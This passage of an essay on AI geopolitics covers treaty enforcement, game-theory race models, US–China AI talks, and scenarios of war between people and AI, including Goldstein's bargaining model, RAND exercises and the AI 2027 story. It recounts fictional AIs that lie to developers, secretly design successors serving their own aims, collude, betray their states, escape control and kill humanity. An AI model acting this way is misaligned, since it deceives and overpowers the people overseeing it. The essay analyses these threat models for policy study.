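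Their objection is weaker against the MIRI draft than against limits on military AI. A cap on large training runs applies to armed forces and companies alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish military training from civilian training. They would still have to question researchers and confirm that chips, including those in data centres that armed forces use, are running existing models and not training new ones. The cartel, by contrast, could make weapons more visible but wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

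### Enforcement against violators

Scher and colleagues outline measures against countries that refuse to comply, starting with export controls, sanctions and visa bans and ending with "Disrupt ASI development if needed" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). This last measure might mean seizing a shipment of chips if the country is small, but if it is a nuclear power, it could mean the kinds of cyberattacks and strikes that states might carry out without any treaty.

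Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Critics replied that enforcing a treaty this way could start a war that destroys humanity. A government might also call a rival's data centre illegal as a pretext for an attack.

Proponents answer that a world without the agreement is more dangerous. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and they warn that a race could itself lead to war if AI undermined nuclear deterrence. They also expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring in almost everyone else without fighting.

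The case for attacking a suspected secret AI project depends heavily on the evidence of a violation. Suppose such a project has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, and bombing it has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion. If the project certainly exists and the bombs would certainly stop it, the attack prevents 800 million expected deaths and causes 100 million. If there is only a 20 percent chance that the project exists, and the bombs would stop it half the time, the attack prevents 80 million expected deaths and still causes 100 million. Good inspection therefore makes enforcement both safer and more effective. A government that had expelled the inspectors would attract the most suspicion and also be the easiest to misjudge.

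The coalition also couldn't coerce its two leading members, the United States and China. If China broke the agreement, the United States could impose sanctions, resume its own AI development or risk a great-power war, much as it could without a treaty. Acheson's criticism of Baruch applies here too. The agreement between the two countries would last mainly because each preferred it to an AI race.

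### When would states prefer to stop?

Three recent papers use game theory to ask when that would be true. The simplest, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two equal countries that each choose a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets a payoff of *A* and the second gets *B*. If either country speeds up, both lose *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. If only one speeds up, the slower country has a chance *x*, below 0.5, of finishing first.

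Speeding up against a slower rival gives an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, this is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If *c* is less than 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If *c* is more than 1.6, it is stable for both to go slower, but it is also stable for both to race, because a country whose rival is racing suffers *c* either way and does better by racing too.

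With the same payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 1.6/*c*. That chance has to be above 80 percent if *c* is 2, but only above 32 percent if *c* is 5. Verification and fear of AI can therefore partly substitute for each other.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, cooperation is easier, because the profits from ordinary AI matter more and each country can punish the other for speeding up. This requires two cautious countries to earn more before AGI arrives than two racing ones, which may not be the case, since speed has been very profitable for AI companies. Cooperation also becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating.

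*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes violence more directly. In its first game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country's best choice is sabotage, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Repetition therefore harms peace in this model but helps it in the other, which is a good reason not to rely on either. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to more countries.

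The most hopeful result comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In the paper's model, a state can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and remove the risk. Winning safely has a value of 1, and *C* is the loss from catastrophe on the same scale. *W* is how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1, and *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology.

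For two equally advanced states, the formulas give two thresholds. Below the lower one, racing is the only stable outcome. Above the higher one, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between them, a joint pause and a race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust.

| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
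| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps something, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row a loser gets 0, so if *C* stands for human extinction, it measures how much worse extinction is than losing the race. Leaders who think that subjection to a rival is almost as bad as extinction would have a *C* close to zero and would race, even though 1.6 looks like a very low bar for extinction.

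If one state is ahead, it can pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. This happens for *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6 if the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice and the other assumptions are those of the first row. This gives the leader a reason to insist on inspection before it pauses.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, voters and governments increasingly see AI as dangerous. But their model covers only a temporary halt, after which one of the two states eventually builds superintelligence safely. An open-ended ban would give up that reward. The model also has no inspections and no option to attack, so it can show when states would want to stop but not whether they could do so without fighting.

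### The US–China dialogue

In practice, the United States and China have begun with talks. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Officials held a first exchange in September alongside trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchange candid and constructive. After the Washington summit on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is only the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

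The planned US-China AI incident channel could reduce the risk that one government mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo expects that one likely trigger for a warning would be an agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents, and they would have to agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on.

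Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, has described somewhat wider aims. He said the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In November he added that the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

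Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the commitment Bessent described. In the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

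The dialogue is still very far from producing a limit on superintelligence. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing it. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that present relations allow. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

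The two governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

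## War between people and AI systems

Futurists describe wars among people over whether anyone should build superintelligence, and wars between people and AI systems that have goals and power of their own. A war over building superintelligence could break out before a dangerous AI exists, and even if the AI would have turned out harmless. A war with AI systems requires an AI strong enough to resist governments but not so strong that governments can't fight back.

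### De Garis's two camps

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, has predicted the first conflict for decades. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay written in 1989 (de Garis, 1990), he already expected brain-like computers to raise the main political issue of the next century. He calls a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. He estimated that a human brain handles about 10¹⁶ bits a second and that a hand-held artilect could handle 10⁴⁰. The artilect figure assumes computers that store one bit on a single atom, which he expected by about 2020 and which chip makers are still far from selling.

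*The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) predicts that people will split into two main camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and see this almost as a religious duty. Terrans want to stop them, because artilects might decide to exterminate humanity. A smaller group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. De Garis describes himself as a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private.

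Hugo de Garis expects no compromise between Cosmists, who want to build hugely intelligent machines he calls artilects, and Terrans, who oppose building them. He thinks the risk is zero only if nobody ever builds one, because evolved machines would be too complex to predict and even a factory test could go wrong. Sending the Cosmists to a distant asteroid wouldn't reassure the Terrans, he argues, since the artilects could come back. Cyborgs would make things worse, because Terrans couldn't tell them from ordinary people. He predicts that Terrans would kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. Cosmists, in his view, might value one artilect above a trillion trillion human beings.

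However, his own story contains a compromise. After a disaster involving smart machines, governments ban AI above a safe level of intelligence but allow useful machines below it. The ban fails because a determined minority won't accept it. Some countries refuse to join and may face embargoes, and the Cosmists go underground, perhaps to build a secret armed colony in space.

In a later summary with the same title, de Garis expects a global government to exist by about 2050. The Terrans seize it in a worldwide coup and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, because the Terrans could not win once artilects existed. The Cosmists have prepared for this and fight back. In this version, war breaks out despite political unity, which gives the Terrans a single government to capture, much as Waltz feared.

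### How he reaches billions of deaths

De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths ("gigadeath") by extending a graph that shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He gives no formula, but constant growth from 1 million deaths in 1815 to 50–100 million in 1945 would, if continued, give between 4 and 17 billion for a war in 2090. The higher number is about twice the world's present population.

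The result depends heavily on the first point on the graph. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed between 3 and 6 million people, and starting from 5 million, the same calculation gives between 650 million and 2.8 billion deaths. The graph also leaves out China's Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people around 1860. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also gives inconsistent totals for political deaths in the twentieth century, about 300 million in the summary and about 200 million in his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil. Future weapons could kill billions, but nuclear weapons have made deaths on a similar scale possible for decades, and no such war has happened.

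The scenario also needs two sides of roughly equal strength. De Garis often asks his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, and between 40 and 60 percent say yes. But people who attend such lectures are not typical of the public, and voting yes doesn't show that they would fight. He expects most people to side with the Terrans once they are frightened, so the Cosmists would need exceptional weapons to make up for their smaller numbers.

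His most doubtful assumption today is that progress will be slow. He thought researchers would have to work out the human brain piece by piece over many decades, leaving time for parties and armies to form. He concedes that if machines suddenly began to improve themselves, they could escape human control in seconds and the debate would become irrelevant. Many people now expect AGI to arrive within a decade, without researchers first understanding the brain in detail.

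### Opposition to AI in 2026

De Garis predicted that opponents of AI would turn to arson, sabotage and assassination, and some of the attacks of 2026 fit this. A man fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and a note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS" (Abrams, 2026, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*). Four days later, on 10 April, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors say he carried a list of AI executives and investors with their addresses, while his lawyer says he was in a mental health crisis and committed a property crime at most (The News International, *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*). In September protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026,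 *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*).

Abrams thinks opposition to AI is becoming an extremist worldview of its own, whereas earlier attacks on technology usually served another cause, such as radical environmentalism. Experts also think describing AI as inevitable can make people desperate, Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*.

Nothing like the Terran movement exists. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* found no demonstrable ties between the people behind the April attacks, and none claimed to belong to a shared organisation. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, objects to calling them lone wolves because they take part in the same online world. But the campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI reject violence, and Stop AI's moderators warned the suspect in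 the Altman case that they would ban him for posting about violence. Many opponents of AI worry about water, jobs or the power of technology companies rather than extinction, and governments could address these grievances without banning superintelligence.

Extremist violence can precede a war that the extremists could not have started alone. In October 1859 the abolitionist John Brown raided a federal arsenal with about twenty men, and US Marines defeated them within two days. The American Civil War began eighteen months later, after state governments with money and militias had seceded. A war over superintelligence would probably also need governments on both sides, such as a coalition enforcing a ban on building it and a country that kept trying to.

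### Bargaining with an AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) examines the second conflict in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. They could fight a civil war inside existing countries, so they wouldn't need a state of their own. He assumes this conflict of goals and asks whether it would lead to violence, so he gives no probability of war.

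Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model, in which two sides that each overestimate their chance of winning may be unable to agree on any settlement. He expects disagreements about the odds to be worse between humans and AIs than between states. States can study each other's budgets, weapons and past wars, but nobody has fought an AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of victory, and AIs would have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses, such as immunity to germs. Humans and AIs might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who regard AIs as obedient tools might be certain of winning. This uncertainty would also make bluffing more effective.

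This kind of error is less likely to cause a war if both sides expect the war to be very destructive. If both expected it to destroy more than half of the prize, they could find a deal even if each was certain of victory, because each would demand less than half. But an AI might not care about ruined cities, so it might expect to lose much less than humans would. Humans have an advantage that states lack, because developers can test the same AI thousands of times. The tests help only if the AI behaves similarly outside them, and Goldstein notes that AI systems often surprise their makers in new settings.

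The second cause of war is a commitment problem. AIs tend to become more capable with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may eventually improve themselves. Suppose humans and AIs compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. Humans have a 90 percent chance of winning a war now and a 30 percent chance later, and war now would destroy a fifth of the prize in both rounds. War now is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to the humans. Once the AIs are stronger, they have to concede only what war would then be worth to the humans, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Even if the AIs gave up the whole prize in the first round, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.24 = 1.24, so the humans attack. The AIs could promise more for later, but the humans couldn't hold them to it. A state that fears a rising rival faces the same problem, but Goldstein thinks an AI could rise faster and more abruptly than any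 state has.

Humans and AIs would also be bargaining over their relative power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, as do humans who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground gives a side a military advantage in the next war.

Goldstein also fears that a war with AIs would be hard to limit. The conflict theorist Schelling argued that enemies often keep wars limited by respecting obvious lines, such as a river, a border or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. AIs may have no cities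 or civilians that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

### What institutions could do

Goldstein suggests a remedy for each cause. Better measurement of AI capabilities would make disagreement about the odds less likely, as would AIs that analyse evidence more as people do. Limiting how fast AI improves would reduce the shift in power. In the two-round example, peace becomes possible if a limit keeps the humans' later chance of winning at 55 percent or more and the AIs concede everything today. To make limited war more likely, governments could separate civilian from military AIs, or publish a list that matches each human city to a computer cluster they would destroy in return. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

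Other proposals would give AIs more to lose from war. If AIs had the right to own property and make contracts, they could profit from trade with humans. Becoming citizens of existing democracies or forming a democratic state could also make war less likely, since democracies have almost never fought one another.

Some of these measures conflict. Territory and property would give AIs a reason to keep the peace, but also resources for a war. Goldstein also suggests building AIs that think in very different ways so that they would struggle to act together, but a state of their own would make this easier for them. The evidence on democracies comes entirely from human states, and it is unclear how elections would work if one voter could be copied a million times. Measuring capabilities carries the least risk, because it would be useful even if AIs never had goals that conflict with ours.

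### War or takeover

Goldstein leaves out AIs far stronger than humanity. He compares them to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows. In the model, if an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 percent of the prize, both sides would prefer a settlement, but humans would get between 1 and 2 percent of the prize.

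One objection to predictions of a war with superintelligence is that a far stronger AI wouldn't need one. In the case Bostrom describes, nobody can resist by the time the AI acts. De Garis likewise thinks a true artilect could exterminate humanity easily, so he expects the war to come earlier and to be fought among people.

In a war, both sides can keep fighting for some time, while in a takeover one side gains control before the other can organise any resistance. A takeover might kill nobody or everybody. If an AI killed every human without a battle, this would not count as a war under the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, so a low chance of war with AI does not mean that AI is safe. A bloodless takeover would also unite the world, since an AI that nobody could resist would be a singleton.

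Which outcome is more likely depends largely on how long AIs and humans remain about equally strong. Ten years would leave time to bargain, and to go to war if bargaining failed, but if the period lasted only three months, resistance might become impossible before governments agreed that they had an enemy. While the two sides were about equal, humans would have the stronger motive to attack, because their relative strength would be declining. An AI that expected to become stronger would do better to wait, unless it expected its developers to replace it first.

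### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how American officials and analysts might respond to an AI that controls physical systems. It ran the two-hour Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025). Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

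In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

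The players' advice in the first turn depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in a broad coalition, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could have turned an AI's attack into a war between states. They found some steps that made sense in every case, including protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

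In the second turn, players in all four runs wanted to strike back at the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to understand the AI's aims so that they could communicate with it. Goldstein expects this kind of information to be missing. Some players thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed. Many thought existing capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response to such a widespread AI might be nearly impossible.

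Smith and colleagues concluded that the government should prepare before such a crisis. The players prioritized faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure with backups and secure communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They also wanted a back channel to China for this particular danger. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could become something similar.

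The exercise is better evidence of what American officials would lack in a conflict with AI than of how the conflict would go, because the designers decided in advance that the AI would escape control and spread, nobody played China or the AI, and no rules determined whether the players' measures worked. The players' interest in working with China is still relevant to political unity, since a hostile AI could give a world union the outside enemy it would otherwise lack. But the players asked for diplomatic channels and joint emergency measures, which are far less than a common government.

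## What written scenarios and war games show

A real crisis over AI would probably involve several causes of war at once. A government losing the AI race might also want Taiwan's chip factories, suspect its rival of sabotage and rely on an AI adviser that nobody fully understood. Scenario writers describe such a crisis from beginning to end, and war-game designers ask people to play it out.

The most detailed and widely read of these stories is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard. They and three co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They set the story in 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They first wrote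 the ending they found most plausible, then a more hopeful one, which was harder to write.

### How the two powers come close to war

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads the AI race, and the Chinese government gathers its best researchers around a company called DeepCent. In 2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and some Communist Party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

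By August AI systems do most of the research in both companies. They speed up progress by a factor of 25 at OpenBrain and 10 at DeepCent, so the gap is likely to grow. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks want to act against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, but the American government would rather extend its lead.

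In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it while DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

### The race ending

If the committee decides to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The Chinese leader fears that America could soon overthrow his government and that the AIs might escape everyone's control, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The president refuses because America is winning.

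In the *AI 2027* scenario, an American AI called Agent-5 convinces the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying weapons, including some for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. The Chinese AIs make the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Each government lets its AI run more of its factories and armed forces. Soon both have new missiles, interceptors and swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the build-up might include a few thousand undersea drones able to follow the enemy's nuclear submarines and attack them all at once.

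This looks like the start of an enormous war, but in 2029 the United States and China agree to stop. They replace both countries' AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1, which they believe will work for the good of both countries. In fact the two AIs have designed it to serve their own aims, because they prefer sharing the world to fighting over it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The two countries never go to war, and the world ends up under a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

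### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, researchers find proof that Agent-4 has been lying and shut it down. OpenBrain replaces it with a less capable AI whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead. The president then forces the five next-best American companies to stop their own projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, giving OpenBrain five times as much computing power as DeepCent.

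China now fears that it will never catch up. In December 2027 it wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if America won't agree. Engineers think they could verify a deal, for example with sealed devices that report what each chip is doing. But neither government wants to look weak or fully trusts the devices, so they do nothing. Two months later the president asks OpenBrain's latest AI for advice. It says he could hold back and let China overtake, race until America can crush China, or make a deal. It warns that racing could lead to nuclear war. The president chooses to race, hoping that China won't fight or that the two countries could settle before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

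The AIs make the bargain themselves in July 2028. DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, secretly tells its American counterpart, Safer-4, that it doesn't care about China and would betray the country for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4, which is loyal to its American owners, has the stronger position, so it gets most of those resources. The two also draft a public treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty.

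In *AI 2027*, large protests for democracy break out in China around 2030. The government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Similar changes follow elsewhere. Countries eventually join a "highly-federalized world government" that carries the United Nations name but is obviously under American control.

Power in this nominal world federation belongs to whoever commands the AIs, at first a committee of 10 to 20 American executives and officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee ever gives up this power. If it does, control passes first to the US Congress, where the other members of the federation have no seats. Wendt would expect trouble from such a union, because he thinks people who are merely subdued keep struggling for recognition.

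### How the treaty would bind both sides

Both endings solve the commitment problem in the same way. Each country gradually replaces its AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, and Consensus-1 puts enforcing the treaty above any later order. *AI 2027* gives the example of a country that breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30 percent complete. If each country's AI-run forces have a strength of 100, the country that cheats has 70 left and has to fight the 30 that now obey the treaty as well as its rival's 100.

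The protection is weaker if one country is much stronger. Suppose America's forces have a strength of 500 and China's 100, the same ratio as OpenBrain's computing power to DeepCent's. When 30 percent of the chips are new, America could break the treaty with 350 against 150 + 100 = 250, and would probably win. In general, a country *S* times as strong as its rival keeps the upper hand until it has replaced a share *f* of its own chips, where

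*f* = (*S* − 1) / (2*S*)

With *S* = 5, this is 40 percent. Until then China would depend on whatever had restrained America before the treaty, especially nuclear weapons. The two countries could shorten this period by replacing the most important chips first, as Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest, or America could start before China.

The arithmetic also depends on Consensus-1 enforcing the treaty both governments think they have signed. It does not do so in the race ending, and in the slowdown ending it enforces a second treaty that China's leaders know nothing about. To rule this out, people would have to understand an AI that more capable AIs had designed.

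### What keeps the peace, and what might break it

The most important assumption in the slowdown ending is that China doesn't attack, even though its leaders watch the balance of power shift against them from December 2027 to July 2028 and fail to get a slowdown. In the two-period example, a state attacks when the decline it expects is too large for its rival to compensate, and in this scenario America offers no compensation. The obvious reason for China to hold back is fear of nuclear retaliation. If that fear weakened because Chinese leaders expected to lose their country anyway, the most likely result would be an attack on Taiwan or on American data centres in early 2028, before either side had many robots to fight with.

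Avoiding war also depends on sabotage staying limited to cyberattacks. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25 percent at the end of 2027 and by 40 percent two months later. China tolerates this. But a government losing ground partly because of foreign sabotage might well respond with missiles, especially if an attack on a power supply had killed people or an intrusion seemed aimed at its nuclear forces.

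The peace in July 2028 depends on DeepCent-2 betraying China. If it were loyal, it would probably demand guarantees against regime change, and the negotiations might fail or produce a fairer treaty. If China's leaders discovered the secret bargain before most of the chips had been replaced, they would have to choose between fighting at once and losing their state. If they discovered it a few months later, they would probably be too late to do anything.

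Then a nuclear-armed government has to fall without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. The coup of 2030 is bloodless, presumably because the AIs control or can disable the weapons a desperate leader might use. Russia, which hints at "strategic countermeasures" in 2028, must eventually give in too. If Russia kept submarines that the American AIs couldn't find, it could stay outside the federation, which would then cover only part of the world.

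The slowdown ending requires researchers to make superintelligence safe within months, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call an optimistic assumption. If the researchers failed, the result would resemble the race ending, in which the great powers stay at peace but almost everyone then dies.

### Later scenarios by the same group

Kokotajlo and his team don't recommend either ending. Their *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes what they think should happen instead. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Researchers use the time before then to learn how to control it, and governments spread its power widely and keep the process reversible.

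Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's matching advice, which is for all major powers to join a deal, with companies in several countries improving their AI slowly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo also wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check what they are doing. This would make a deal easier to verify and calm rivals who feared a hidden breakthrough. It would also give those rivals research secrets that spies have to steal in *AI 2027*, so a leading company would have good reason to resist.

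Plan A requires human leaders to accept roughly the bargain that the American president refuses in the earlier story, and to keep it from 2027 to 2040. If the deal had, for illustration, a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about an even chance (0.95¹³) of lasting those 13 years. At least three American presidential elections fall in that period. Consensus-1 makes promises believable because nobody can repeal it. A reversible deal is less dangerous if it turns out badly, but each country has to keep worrying that the other will leave.

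*AI 2027* also simplifies the race by giving OpenBrain a clear lead over its American competitors. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives it two strong rivals, each only a month behind. More competitors could mean more AIs with separate aims, which would make a bargain harder to reach. A reader's comment on the 2026 scenario describes its Consensus-1 as the ruler of Earth. By this account, it would use robot police to limit Agent-4 to a quarter of the resources in space and another AI, Deep-2, to half, leaving a quarter for humans. The AIs in this scenario divide resources much as states might divide territory, except that they also create a government able to enforce the division.

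### What human players did

In war games, players who didn't write the scenario make some of the choices. RAND ran its Two Moonshots exercise six times, with players advising the American president under a simulated national security adviser. In the first turn, they learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had built something that qualified as AGI and asked the government for direct support.

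The players first had to judge whether to believe these claims, and they wanted the government to be able to check them quickly. Many favoured investing in American AI companies and relaxing energy rules, and some thought the companies could use sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed much more about China. Predd and colleagues found that players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or act against the Chinese programme, while those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

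Players who thought the first country with AGI would keep a lasting lead were more willing to consider options that could make a crisis with China less stable. How quickly players thought America had to act depended partly on what they meant by AGI, so two advisers with different definitions could hear the same intelligence report and recommend opposite policies.

RAND did not assign these beliefs at random, so the exercise can't show that they caused the recommendations. A player who already distrusted China might have found the idea of a first-mover advantage more convincing. To separate the effect of the belief from that of distrust, the designers could tell a random half of the groups that experts expected any lead to last six months, and tell the rest that they expected it to be permanent. All the players also advised the same government, so no Chinese team could react to American acceleration.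 Such a team might have offered talks or prepared to attack, and the danger of war depends largely on which.

Players do meet such reactions in Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams act for governments and technology companies that are developing AI. In 2024 its designers Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years. They found that races were destabilising and that players repeatedly made international agreements, which often proved fragile. They also found that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These conclusions come from the facilitators' experience and are useful for noticing patterns, but how often an outcome occurred in the games doesn't show how likely it is in the world.

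Together, these games and *AI 2027* suggest that getting two rivals to sign an agreement is easier than making them keep it. That fits Fearon's theory, but the designers of such games have often read it and may have built it into the rules.

### Several worlds instead of one

Another way to write scenarios is to describe several worlds that differ in one main assumption. For example, the main effect of AI might be much better predictions about politics, markets and war, and the scenarios could differ in who has the best ones. If a single government did, it could watch the whole world and act against rivals early. Other governments would mostly accommodate it, and there would be little open violence. If several great powers had equally good predictions, each might build a regional bloc whose members shared data and distrusted outsiders. If everyone had access to good predictions, citizens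 could see more easily how a policy would affect them, and states might prefer flexible agreements to permanent alliances. But wide access could also cause turmoil in divided democracies and encourage some regions to secede.

None of these worlds has a world government. Even in the first, other states survive and sometimes restrain the strongest one. War could become less attractive if both sides could better predict how it would end. But better prediction wouldn't make either side's promises believable, so a state might see a preventive war coming and still be unable to avoid it.

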